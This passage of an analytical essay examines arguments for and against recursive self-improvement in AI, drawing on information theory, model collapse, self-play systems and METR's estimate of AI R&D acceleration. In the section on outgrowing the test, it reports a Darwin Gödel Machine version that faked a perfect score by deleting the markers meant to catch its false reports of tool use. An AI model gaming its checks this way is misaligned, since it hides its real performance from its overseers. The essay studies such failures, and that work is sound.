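Improvements may also get harder to find. In the longer paper, Yampolskiy expects a burst of easy gains followed by rarer and smaller ones. He gives the example of running a program that speeds up other programs on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. The faster version applies the same optimizations in less time, so it is no better at finding further savings.

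As a simple case, suppose each improvement halves the share of proposals that help, and the first improvement takes 1,000 tests on average. The second then takes 2,000, and the first twenty together take about a billion, so progress would soon become very slow. But if each improvement also makes the system twice as good at choosing what to propose, the two effects cancel, and every improvement takes about 1,000 tests. A self-improving system could therefore speed up or stall, depending on which effect is stronger.

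### Chollet's case without the theorem

Removing the no free lunch theorem from Chollet's essay leaves most of it standing. His best argument is about bottlenecks, and it has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a fraction f of the time that AI research takes goes on things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes s times faster, the research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

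1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f were one half, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress by a factor of 50, which corresponds to an f of about 2%. Chollet writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which would put f close to 1. (The fraction isn't really fixed. Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.) This large disagreement is about how research works, which people can investigate.

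Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on its environment also holds in a weaker form. Yudkowsky agrees that a system needs some experience to apply broad expectations to a particular problem, but says it may not need much. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Go is a favourable case because the rules determine who won. A system that needs results from a slow chemical experiment has to wait for them, however clever it is. But a slow experiment only delays progress, and Chollet's argument requires the delays to grow as fast as the system's abilities.

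Chollet's argument from history is weaker. He claims that complex systems never grow exponentially, but Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, though he attributes this to how people organise it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, likes parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists keep using its results to build better tools. More recent evidence also points to acceleration, at least at one company. Salvaggio cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models lately improved about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

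Sceptics now have better arguments than the no free lunch theorem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists three: that a system gets worse when trained on its own output without an outside signal, that computing power and physics may prevent runaway growth, and that current systems lack the judgement to choose good research problems. The survey adds that these arguments don't limit what AI can achieve through bounded self-improvement under human direction.

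Diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion without stopping progress. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI systems will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, which will then grow at a rapidly accelerating rate. A sceptic can accept that AI systems will gain this ability but deny that their intelligence will grow that way.

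The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes Chollet's own plans for reaching AGI. It also reports his comparison of skill to driving on existing roads and of intelligence to building new ones. A machine could be much better than people at handling new situations in this world without being any good at the vast majority of conceivable problems.

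## Does a program without outside input run out of information?

Another argument against self-improving AI uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of something. A program running without input can hardly increase its Kolmogorov complexity, however often it rewrites itself. Unlike the no free lunch theorem, this argument doesn't rely on averages over possible problems.

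Suppose a program L bits long prints a second program, the second prints a third, and so on for n rewrites. The last program may look long and intricate, but it has a short description, made up of the first program, the number n, and an instruction to keep running each program's output. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the last program is at most about

L + log₂ n

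plus a constant for the instruction. A million rewrites therefore add some 20 bits, and a billion add 30.

The second term in the bound allows complexity to rise, but people sometimes leave it out, as if complexity couldn't rise at all. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample to that version on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman machines. A machine keeps printing copies of itself, adding one to a model number each time. All the copies are different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some copy must be more complex than the original. McCabe (2008) replied on the list, agreeing but citing a more general theorem that the complexity of a program's output is at most that of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant.

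### Leaving out the environment

De Blanc and McCabe were taking part in a discussion that Matt Mahoney had started. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. He listed arguments against it, including the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity).

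His criteria for a model excluded genetic algorithms, in which random changes are "followed by selection by an external fitness function not of the agent's choosing", and agents that receive outside information about how to improve. In a message from that September, which Denis (2008) quotes in a reply, he wrote that evolution, machine learning and human education aren't self-improvement. Self-improvement in his sense "does not make use of external information not available at the start".

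Dembski applies his law to organisms, which have an environment, so his critics have to point out what the environment contributes. Mahoney excludes the environment by definition, which makes his argument much cleaner but also means that his result doesn't apply to evolution or to a language model that learns from text.

In Mahoney's formal model, as Yampolskiy describes it, a goal gives every output a score, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising the longer it runs. A self-improving program prints a successor that scores higher on the same goal, the successor prints a better one, and so on without end. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that only a "very limited amount of knowledge gain" would be possible in practice.

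But the model allows endless improvement with almost no added complexity. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and each version prints the time it has run multiplied by its version number. Every version beats the one before, though only the version number changes. The goal is silly, but it satisfies the idea behind the definition. Similarly, Mahoney conceded in the September message that under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program whose results would improve if it had more time.

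### Anton's argument

In a Twitter thread, a user called Anton applies the bound to real AI systems. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes most of the thread. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world "given available information". He argues that a more intelligent program must have higher Kolmogorov complexity, because it captures more of the world's complexity. To improve itself, a program would therefore have to print a program more complex than itself, which he says is a contradiction.

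In Anton's definition, available information comes from the world, but his contradiction holds only for a program that receives no input. Suppose a program of a few hundred bits reads a thermometer every hour for ten years and prints a successor that contains the readings. If each of the 87,600 readings includes 3 unpredictable bits, the successor has more than 260,000 bits of complexity. Without input, the same gain would take about 2^260,000 rewrites. McCabe's theorem covers both cases because it counts the complexity of the input. He added that any real device has hugely complex input, so "the whole issue is moot".

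Mahoney's first message gives a biological example of this. He put the genetic information behind a human brain at about 10^7 bits and the knowledge a brain can learn at about 10^9 bits, a hundred times as much, so nearly all of that knowledge must come from experience. The LessWrong post agrees with Anton that the bound holds for a program that writes its successor before observing anything, which is Mahoney's case.

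Anton's other premise, that better predictors are more complex, fails even for a program with no input. The post's main reply is that mistakes take information to describe. A predictor that goes wrong in a thousand unrelated ways may be enormously complex, while a short program for ideal reasoning would have little complexity and predict better. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them, and the second uses a parabola. If each measurement includes 5 bits of random error, the first program can't be compressed below about 500 bits. The second needs only a short formula and three numbers: the ball's starting height, its speed and the Moon's gravity. The first program could also fit a parabola to its stored measurements and output the second program, which would be simpler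 and predict better.

Another commenter suggests, more charitably, that Anton may have meant that the first program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. In that case, a better predictor can't be shorter. But as someone else in the thread replies, very few programs are the shortest at their level of performance, and an AI system written by people is very unlikely to be one of them.

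A commenter cites a theorem close to what Anton wanted. A program that can eventually predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must have roughly that much complexity itself. This is because a short addition to any predictor's code can generate a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The predictor is wrong about this sequence at every step, even though the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. The theorem depends on requiring the program to predict every such sequence, much as the no free lunch theorem depends on counting every problem. The weather isn't generated by reversing a forecaster's predictions, so a forecaster can improve a great deal without being able to predict every sequence.

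### Perfect play at tic-tac-toe

The gap between description length and ability is easiest to see in a game small enough to solve completely, such as tic-tac-toe. A program that contains the rules and chooses its moves at random plays poorly. It loses about 58% of the time when it moves second against another random player.

Now add a few lines of code that work backwards from finished games. If the opponent has just completed three in a row, the player to move has lost, and a full board without three in a row is a draw. Every earlier position gets its label from the positions that can follow it:

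- it is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position
- it is lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position
- otherwise it is a draw

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, and in 4,520 of them a player still has to move. The program labels every position, then prints a successor program that never loses, because it contains a table with a best move for each of those 4,520 positions.

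At 4 bits per move, the table takes up about 18,000 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is much lower, because a few hundred characters of rules and solver can generate it. The successor's complexity is therefore at most that of the original program plus a small constant. The program has gone from random moves to perfect play without any outside information.

The first program already specified perfect play, but it still lost most of its games until it ran the solver. The difference between specifying perfect play and computing it may seem pedantic in tic-tac-toe, which a computer can solve in less than a second, but it matters enormously in chess. A program hardly longer than this one could specify a best move for every chess position, but no computer could finish running it. The rules of chess and a complete table of perfect play therefore have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, which measures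 the length of the shortest program and doesn't count how long that program takes to run.

Several replies to Anton make this point about time. One commenter says that programs can improve by finding faster programs that provably draw the same conclusions. Another describes two copies of a Go program that differ only in whether they play one practice game or 10^20 before a match. Their source code differs by a few characters, but someone who wants a strong opponent today would choose the copy that has already played its 10^20 games.

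Yampolskiy offers a short proof that seems to rule all this out. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself into one that can, the rewriting is part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. In the proof, "can solve" covers anything a program could eventually do after any amount of work. The random tic-tac-toe player could play perfectly in that sense, even though it lost.

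Skill at tic-tac-toe has a limit, since nobody can improve on perfect play. Yampolskiy gives checkers as a larger game that researchers have solved completely. But this limit comes from the game, not from the complexity bound, which would be the same if the program had stopped at beginner level.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

Yudkowsky answered the complexity argument well before the exchange about Anton. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2008), he accepts that a closed system without true randomness can't gain Kolmogorov complexity, but denies that this limits its intelligence. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe where life evolves, develops science and spreads between galaxies. Everything this civilisation learns still has a combined complexity of about 400 bits, because the original program generates it all. The person who wrote the program is far more complex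 than the civilisation but much less capable.

He also points out that a part can be more complex than the whole. Simple laws might generate a whole universe, but a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where the Earth is, which could take a vast amount of information. He says that someone who swallowed a bucket of random bits would become more complex but no better at mathematics.

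The figure of 400 bits is a guess, and the program needs unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky admits that a self-improving mind on a laptop might do much worse in practice. His example refutes the claim that low complexity makes such a mind impossible, but it doesn't show that one is feasible.

One ability that does require complexity is solving the halting problem, which means deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. A program that answers correctly for every program up to N bits long must be nearly N bits long itself. Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't mean adding complexity adds the ability. Outside input wouldn't obviously help either. If a light in the sky flashed the right answers, an observer who couldn't check them would have no good reason to trust it.

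He accepts that there is a limit to what a mind without senses could work out. For example, it couldn't find the 100th Busy Beaver number, which is the longest that any Turing machine with 100 internal states can run before it stops. But he puts the limit at the level of his simulated civilisation, and he thinks it also applies to people who can look at the stars.

### A measure for observers with limited time

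*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a measure of information that takes computing time into account. The paper starts with the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training method both have short descriptions, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no new information. Yet it plays better than any human, and its learned settings fill megabytes.

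Their measure, epiplexity, is meant to capture what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Take all the programs that predict the data X within a time limit T, and find the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data given P's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures the structure this observer can find, and the second measures what still looks random to the observer.

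Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The team trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models learned a simple pattern almost at once, and there was little more to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were random. With rule 54, they kept improving, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost the same length, but they produce very different amounts of learnable structure.

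This structure depends on the observer. In another experiment with rule 54, models with less computing power learned increasingly elaborate regularities in how patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. Epiplexity then dropped sharply, since an observer with enough computing power to run the rule doesn't need those regularities.

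Epiplexity doesn't measure ability either. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a lot of structure that is useless for a particular task. Their chess experiment gives some evidence that the two are connected. They trained models on the same games, written with either the moves first or the final board first. The models that saw the board first had to work out which moves could have led to it, and they learned more structure. These models did no better on chess puzzles but were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. The theory is less developed than the experiments. The team proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which for a million bits would be only about 20 bits times some constant. The evidence for larger amounts comes from trained networks.

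### Two safes

A similar argument uses mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Let X be something a program is supposed to learn about, D its data, and Z whatever it computes from the data. If the data are its only connection to X, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

This is the data processing inequality. The proof counts what D and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z | D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D | Z)

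Anyone who already has the data learns nothing more about X from the result, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the data processing inequality to a closed loop, in which each version of a model learns only from the previous version's output. In such a loop, the mutual information between the model and its task can't rise from one version to the next. They describe model collapse as the predicted outcome, but the inequality alone doesn't predict collapse, because it allows the information to stay the same. As they acknowledge, the losses come from practical causes such as finite samples and imperfect training.

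Straňák (2026), in *Entropic Limits of Iterative Computation in Generative AI*, goes further and calls the decline "mathematically inevitable". He suggests that each round of training on model output loses between 18% and 33% of the remaining information, although he presents the underlying rates as hypotheses to test. He also proposes an "AI Theorem" that any computation that keeps updating itself without outside input or correction must eventually drift into noise. He calls this a conceptual principle, not a formal theorem, but it is false as a general claim. A program can copy its tic-tac-toe table exactly a million times, and the last table will be as good as the first. Straňák's account fits noisy processes better, and he accepts that human feedback or fresh data can stop the decline.

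Li and colleagues report a closed loop that failed. They trained a model to judge whether responses followed a user's instructions, but had it infer the criteria itself and learn from its own verdicts. It grew stricter with every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses hadn't changed. This is good evidence that such loops can fail, but the inequality is equally consistent with a judge that became more lenient or stayed the same.

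Even when mutual information can't rise, computation can make it usable. Suppose a safe opens with the smaller of two prime numbers, and a program is given only their product. If the product is 391, the primes must be 17 and 23, so the program has complete information about the combination from the start. This is still true when the primes are hundreds of digits long, but the program can't open the safe until it has factored the product. Factoring makes the information usable without adding any mutual information. If the combination were instead chosen by tossing coins in another room, the program would have no information about it, and computation couldn't provide any.

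Tic-tac-toe is like the first safe. The rules determine the best moves, so an ideal reasoner who knows the rules has no uncertainty about the best moves. The mutual information between the program and the best moves is therefore zero whether the program plays at random or perfectly.

### Dembski's law with a working measure

The general theorem that McCabe cited is close to what Dembski tried to prove in 2002. In symbols, for any computable function f and input x,

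K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. Dembski never explained how to measure the information in f. Here it is the length of the shortest program for f. Devine's version of the law, which also uses Kolmogorov complexity, gains from the same change of measure.

In both arguments, the next step is to conclude that because the amount of information can't rise, ability can't rise either. Dembski's calculation that a deterministic program adds 0 bits would apply equally to the tic-tac-toe solver and to a second copy of *Hamlet*. But the solver's table turns a bad player into a perfect one, while a second *Hamlet* gives its owner nothing new to read. Yudkowsky jokes that Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist, to illustrate the related mistake of assuming that whatever builds a clever system must be at least as clever.

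The Kolmogorov argument doesn't rely on Dembski's displacement argument. It involves no random draw from a collection of searches or landscapes, so it has the advantage that nobody has to defend a uniform distribution over them. It also doesn't depend on the first program being improbable or having a designer.

One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that Anton's argument would also prove evolution impossible. A defender could answer that organisms have an environment, which is right but doesn't remove the difficulty. If the universe as a whole runs on simple laws and has no outside input, as Yudkowsky supposes, the bound has applied to it throughout the history of life. Complex organisms evolved anyway. (Quantum events may add true randomness, which would raise the universe's complexity, but random bits alone don't explain an eye.)

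### Facts that computing can't reveal

A defender of the bound can still make a strong claim about facts that don't follow from anything the program already has. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and seals the results in an envelope. A program with no contact with the tosses will guess 500 of them correctly on average, and so will every successor it writes. If it started with 100 of the results, it and its best successors will average 550. By the data processing inequality, rewriting the program can't reveal any of the others. A program without outside input could print all 2^1000 possible sequences, but it couldn't identify the right one.

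How much this matters depends on the task. In chess or arithmetic, everything a player or calculator needs follows from the rules, and the obstacle is computing time. A program navigating a city needs to know where the streets are. In a separate message, Mahoney suggested that the simplest possible self-improving system might need "some model of the environment of unknown complexity". A program that already has a lot of data may be able to improve for a long time by drawing new conclusions from it. For example, a program with a library of medical papers and no further input might work out that two findings together suggest a treatment. But if nothing in the library settles whether the treatment damages the liver, the program can't find out by rewriting itself.

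## What does outside feedback add to self-improving AI?

A program that can't work out from its library whether a treatment damages the liver could still find out by arranging a trial. The result would be outside feedback, a signal about success that the system doesn't determine itself. Current arguments about self-improving AI are mostly over how much outside feedback a system needs and what can supply it.

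The computer scientist Hector Zenil (2026) gives the most developed argument that a self-improving system must fail without outside feedback, in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*. He calls a self-improvement loop closed to the extent that its training data, evaluator and evidence all come from one family of models. He argues that such a loop can become more consistent with itself without becoming better at anything.

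### A model that imitates itself

Zenil's formal result starts with a model that learns to reproduce the output of its previous version. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions, which is smallest when they are identical. A model that imitates itself perfectly therefore never changes, however many rounds of training it goes through. In practice, each version learns from a limited sample, so it does change, but nothing directs the changes toward improvement.

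Variety tends to decline, and the rate can be calculated for a model that only learns frequencies. Let variety be the chance that two random outputs differ. If each version learns from N outputs of the one before, two outputs of the new version have a 1/N chance of tracing back to the same item in that sample, which makes them identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two outputs of the old version. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/N. With 1,000 outputs per round, expected variety halves after about 693 rounds.

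Outside data can reduce a model's error. Suppose a share α of each round's data comes from the world, and each version learns its mixture exactly. Each round then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, so with 10% outside data, less than 1% of the original error is left after 44 rounds. An earlier version of the paper concluded that a model would collapse if this share shrank towards zero. Zenil has since corrected this, because even a shrinking share can be enough to remove the error. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error left after n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error never goes away.

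The earlier version also argued that because variety falls in a closed loop, "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible". That doesn't follow, because losing variety is harmful only if the system loses something it needs. For example, a tic-tac-toe player who chooses the first square at random has 3.2 bits of variety in that move, while a perfect player who always opens in the centre has none.

A small experiment in the current version compares closed and open loops. Zenil chose 48 rules from a list of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A program started with eight digits of a sequence and searched the list for rules that fitted them. It then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds, and the results depended on where the added digits came from.

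| Source of each new digit | Later digits predicted correctly | Hidden rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own best guess | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| The true digit at a random position | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| The true digit where the likeliest rules disagreed most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In all three cases, the program chose a rule that fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so the fit did not show that the program was improving.

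Simple counting explains most of this. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, and eight digits supply at most 8 bits, so roughly 5.5 were missing. The program that asked about the most disputed digits needed about five answers on average. The closed loop couldn't find the missing bits because nothing it had contained them. The hidden rule is like the safe combination chosen by coin tosses in another room. The experiment doesn't test cases like chess, where the right answer follows from rules the program already has.

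### Feedback without people

Zenil accepts that a loop can stay open without any human-written data, writing that "the problem is not that humans have left the loop". A program that plays chess against itself generates every game it learns from, but the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject a proof however confident the model is. A model that tries to write faster code can time it, and one that designs an experiment can get the result from an instrument. Dembski's position, by contrast, requires people to keep supplying the information.

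The earlier version conceded less, saying that AlphaZero worked because it had a perfect verifier and that no perfect verifier exists for language, reasoning or physical reality. But a test doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier example of an AI testing proposed successors, a test that wrongly passed 1% of bad proposals still raised the share of real improvements from 0.1% of all proposals to 9% of those that passed. The current version has the more achievable requirement that independent tests can expose the evaluator's mistakes.

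These concessions leave a much narrower thesis than the paper's subtitle suggests. According to the subtitle, the singularity is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit models, such as equations or programs, and testing what follows from them. Zenil defines this by what a system does, not how it is built, so a neural network that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failure would qualify. Coding agents already do this. The argument is a good one against training a model on its own unchecked output, but it gives little reason to expect slow progress from systems that have checks.

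Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* cites the paper as showing that models need constant training on "external, human-generated data", but the argument requires only that the data be external. One reader of the article objected that nobody trains a model entirely on its own output, and that if training goes wrong, engineers delete the failed model and restore the old one. The calculation about variety does assume that each version permanently replaces the last. Engineers can avoid that by keeping a backup, provided they have a way to test which version is better.

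Another reader pointed out that the Sun looks the same no matter how much AI-generated text is online. The reader added that the physical world is therefore a stable source of feedback, but a slow one.

### From AM to AlphaZero

The current experiments follow decades of disappointing ones. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) described how researchers came to call the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Their most common examples were two programs by Douglas Lenat. AM invented mathematical concepts and Eurisko could also revise its own rules of thumb, but both stopped making progress after a promising start. Hall agreed that the evidence up to then supported the sceptics, but he doubted that it applied to every possible machine, because by the same reasoning evolution should have stopped at single-celled life.

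AlphaZero (2017) didn't stall at such a low level. It started with the rules of chess and random play. Its neural network learned to predict who would win from a position and which moves a look-ahead search would choose. Better predictions improved the search, and the improved search gave the network better moves to learn from. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. After 44 million training games, it played Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6.

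AlphaZero's success at chess refutes any general claim that a system must deteriorate if it generates all its own training data. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so this success doesn't show that the method works elsewhere.

### Programs that score their own changes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies a similar idea to computer code. A user supplies a program and a way to score it automatically. Language models propose changes, the scoring code runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps the promising ones to build on. One program it improved was part of the software for training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. The new version ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

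This is a real case of an AI system helping to build its successor, but a 1% saving in training time is too small to produce much feedback. Shorter training also doesn't by itself make the next model better at proposing changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that edits itself. Researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built it from a language model and code that gives the model tools and a workflow. The agent changes this surrounding code, and the researchers' system tests each new version on programming tasks. The system archives working versions, so later ones can branch off from older designs as well as from the current best. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%, with the same language model throughout.

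Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that even this system depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. That would be a serious objection to a claim that the agent improved in isolation. But the agent still improved, just as organisms still adapt when their environment determines which of them survive.

Absolute Zero (2025) goes further by having a model set its own problems. The model writes short Python programs and turns them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that gives a certain result. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. The model is rewarded for setting puzzles that it often gets wrong, but not for ones that it always or never solves. After this training, a model with seven billion parameters scored about 10 percentage points higher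 on average across coding and mathematics tests. The training used no human-written problems, although the model had already learned from a great deal of human text.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows the most dependable checks. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) tried to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean and trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which prepared it for harder statements. It then solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants fully solved.

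People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean's formal language first. If they had left out a condition, Lean might have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that systems learn from, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. Systems that learn from higher-ranked signals have shown stronger self-improvement. Most of these papers are months old, and companies don't publish everything they do, but the pattern is what one would expect if most of the improvement comes from outside feedback.

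### How much does one reward teach?

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit on average, when the system passes half the time. If it passes 1% or 99% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. The system therefore learns very little from a test that is much too hard or too easy. Absolute Zero avoids this by rewarding puzzles of suitable difficulty. Self-play avoids it almost automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player.

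A chess game has three possible results, which carry at most 1.6 bits. AlphaZero's 44 million games therefore supplied at most 70 million bits about who won, or about 9 megabytes. (The look-ahead search gave it much more to learn from, but the program worked that out for itself from the rules and its current network.)

John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab made a similar estimate for language models in their 2025 article "LoRA Without Regret". They estimated that a typical reward provides around 1 bit of information per episode, or attempt at a problem. Ordinary text provides roughly 1 bit per token. A model can therefore learn thousands of bits by copying a 5,000-token solution, but only about one by writing its own and being told only whether it is correct.

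Their example was R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It learned from about 5.3 million attempts at problems, which at one bit each is less than a megabyte of feedback. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. So little feedback was enough because the model had already learned an enormous amount from text, and mainly had to learn which ways of using that knowledge worked.

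A sceptic can take this as evidence that rewards only bring out abilities the model already had. Yue and colleagues supported that view in 2025, when they found that models without reward training could often solve as many problems as the trained versions if they had up to 256 tries at each. But the gain from training still matters. Going from one success in 256 tries to success nearly every time adds about 8 bits in Dembski and Marks's units, and few people would say a mathematician who is right once in 256 attempts is as good as one who is usually right.

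What these bits add also depends on what they are about. A proof checker's verdict, like the best moves in tic-tac-toe, follows from the rules, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it, though a real system does. Both would learn something from the result of a drug trial.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The systems described so far improve on particular tasks, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

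METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

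If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Assuming models improve in step with research, the bottleneck formula that expresses Chollet's argument then implies that things AI can't speed up take at most 58% of research time. Chollet's essay implied a share close to 100%.

The formula doesn't show how far the acceleration can go. If the true share is 55%, Anthropic is already near its limit, since even infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of only 1.8. If the share is 5%, the limit is 20. A single measurement is compatible with both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence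 within a year if the acceleration compounds. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion dispute that it will compound.

Anthropic's loop also isn't closed. Employees still set research directions, experiments run on real computers, and the models don't decide whether their answers to benchmark questions are right. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show that an isolated system can improve itself, but it is evidence against the prediction that progress must slow down as AI does more of the work.

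### When a model marks its own work

The evidence is much less favourable where outside feedback is weak. Huang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to review their answers and correct any mistakes. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first and 89% after two rounds of review. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop it from changing correct answers, its score rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes, but it couldn't reliably tell which answers were mistakes.

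GPT-4 is now an old model, and later training has produced somewhat different results. R1-Zero learned to go back and check its reasoning partway through a problem, although its training rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Outside feedback can apparently teach a model to check itself, a skill it can then use without feedback. It is less certain how well the skill transfers to subjects without clear answers.

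*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a study in which nine language models revised their own translations of literary texts in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful to the original. A model can often detect a clumsy sentence, but if it misinterpreted the original the first time, it may well do so again.

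Zhang and colleagues conclude that current systems lack introspection, the ability to simulate and evaluate their own operation. They draw on the computing pioneer John von Neumann, who thought that machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build machines more complex than themselves. They suggest that introspection may be the corresponding threshold for self-improving AI. Introspection may help a great deal, but it can't be necessary for every process that builds complexity, since single-celled organisms evolved into animals without simulating themselves.

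### Outgrowing the test

Even a good test stops supplying information once the model passes all of it, and then a person or another system has to write a harder one. This is easy in chess, where the model can play a stronger opponent, and fairly easy in mathematics. It is harder when the test is a language model that judges essays or research proposals. The judge may need to improve along with the model, which would require a test for the judge.

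Using a second model as the judge helps less if the two make the same mistakes. Zenil had 26 versions of publicly available language models predict simple sequences of digits, and compared how they departed from a large class of ideal predictors. These departures were more alike within a family of models (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). This exploratory result comes from an artificial task, but it suggests that a developer should be wary of a judge from the same family as the model it judges.

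A system may also learn to defeat the test. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. They used special markers in its records to detect these false reports. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers could trace the change through the archive, but from the score alone, they would have counted it as a success.

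### Choosing what to work on

According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Claude models reportedly wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software as of May 2026, but people still had to decide which problems mattered. The survey separates the difficulty of judging whether a research direction has worked out from that of deciding what is worth testing at all. Better tests help with the first difficulty but not the second.

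Feedback about such choices is slow and scarce. A proof checker can check thousands of proofs in a day, but a researcher who chooses a new field may wait five years to learn whether the choice was good, and even then it can be hard to tell good judgement from luck. Hall thought that each scientist has a limit on what they can learn, but that the scientific community as a whole has no obvious limit. If so, a large group of AI systems might learn from many research choices at once, as a community does, but they would still have to wait for the results.

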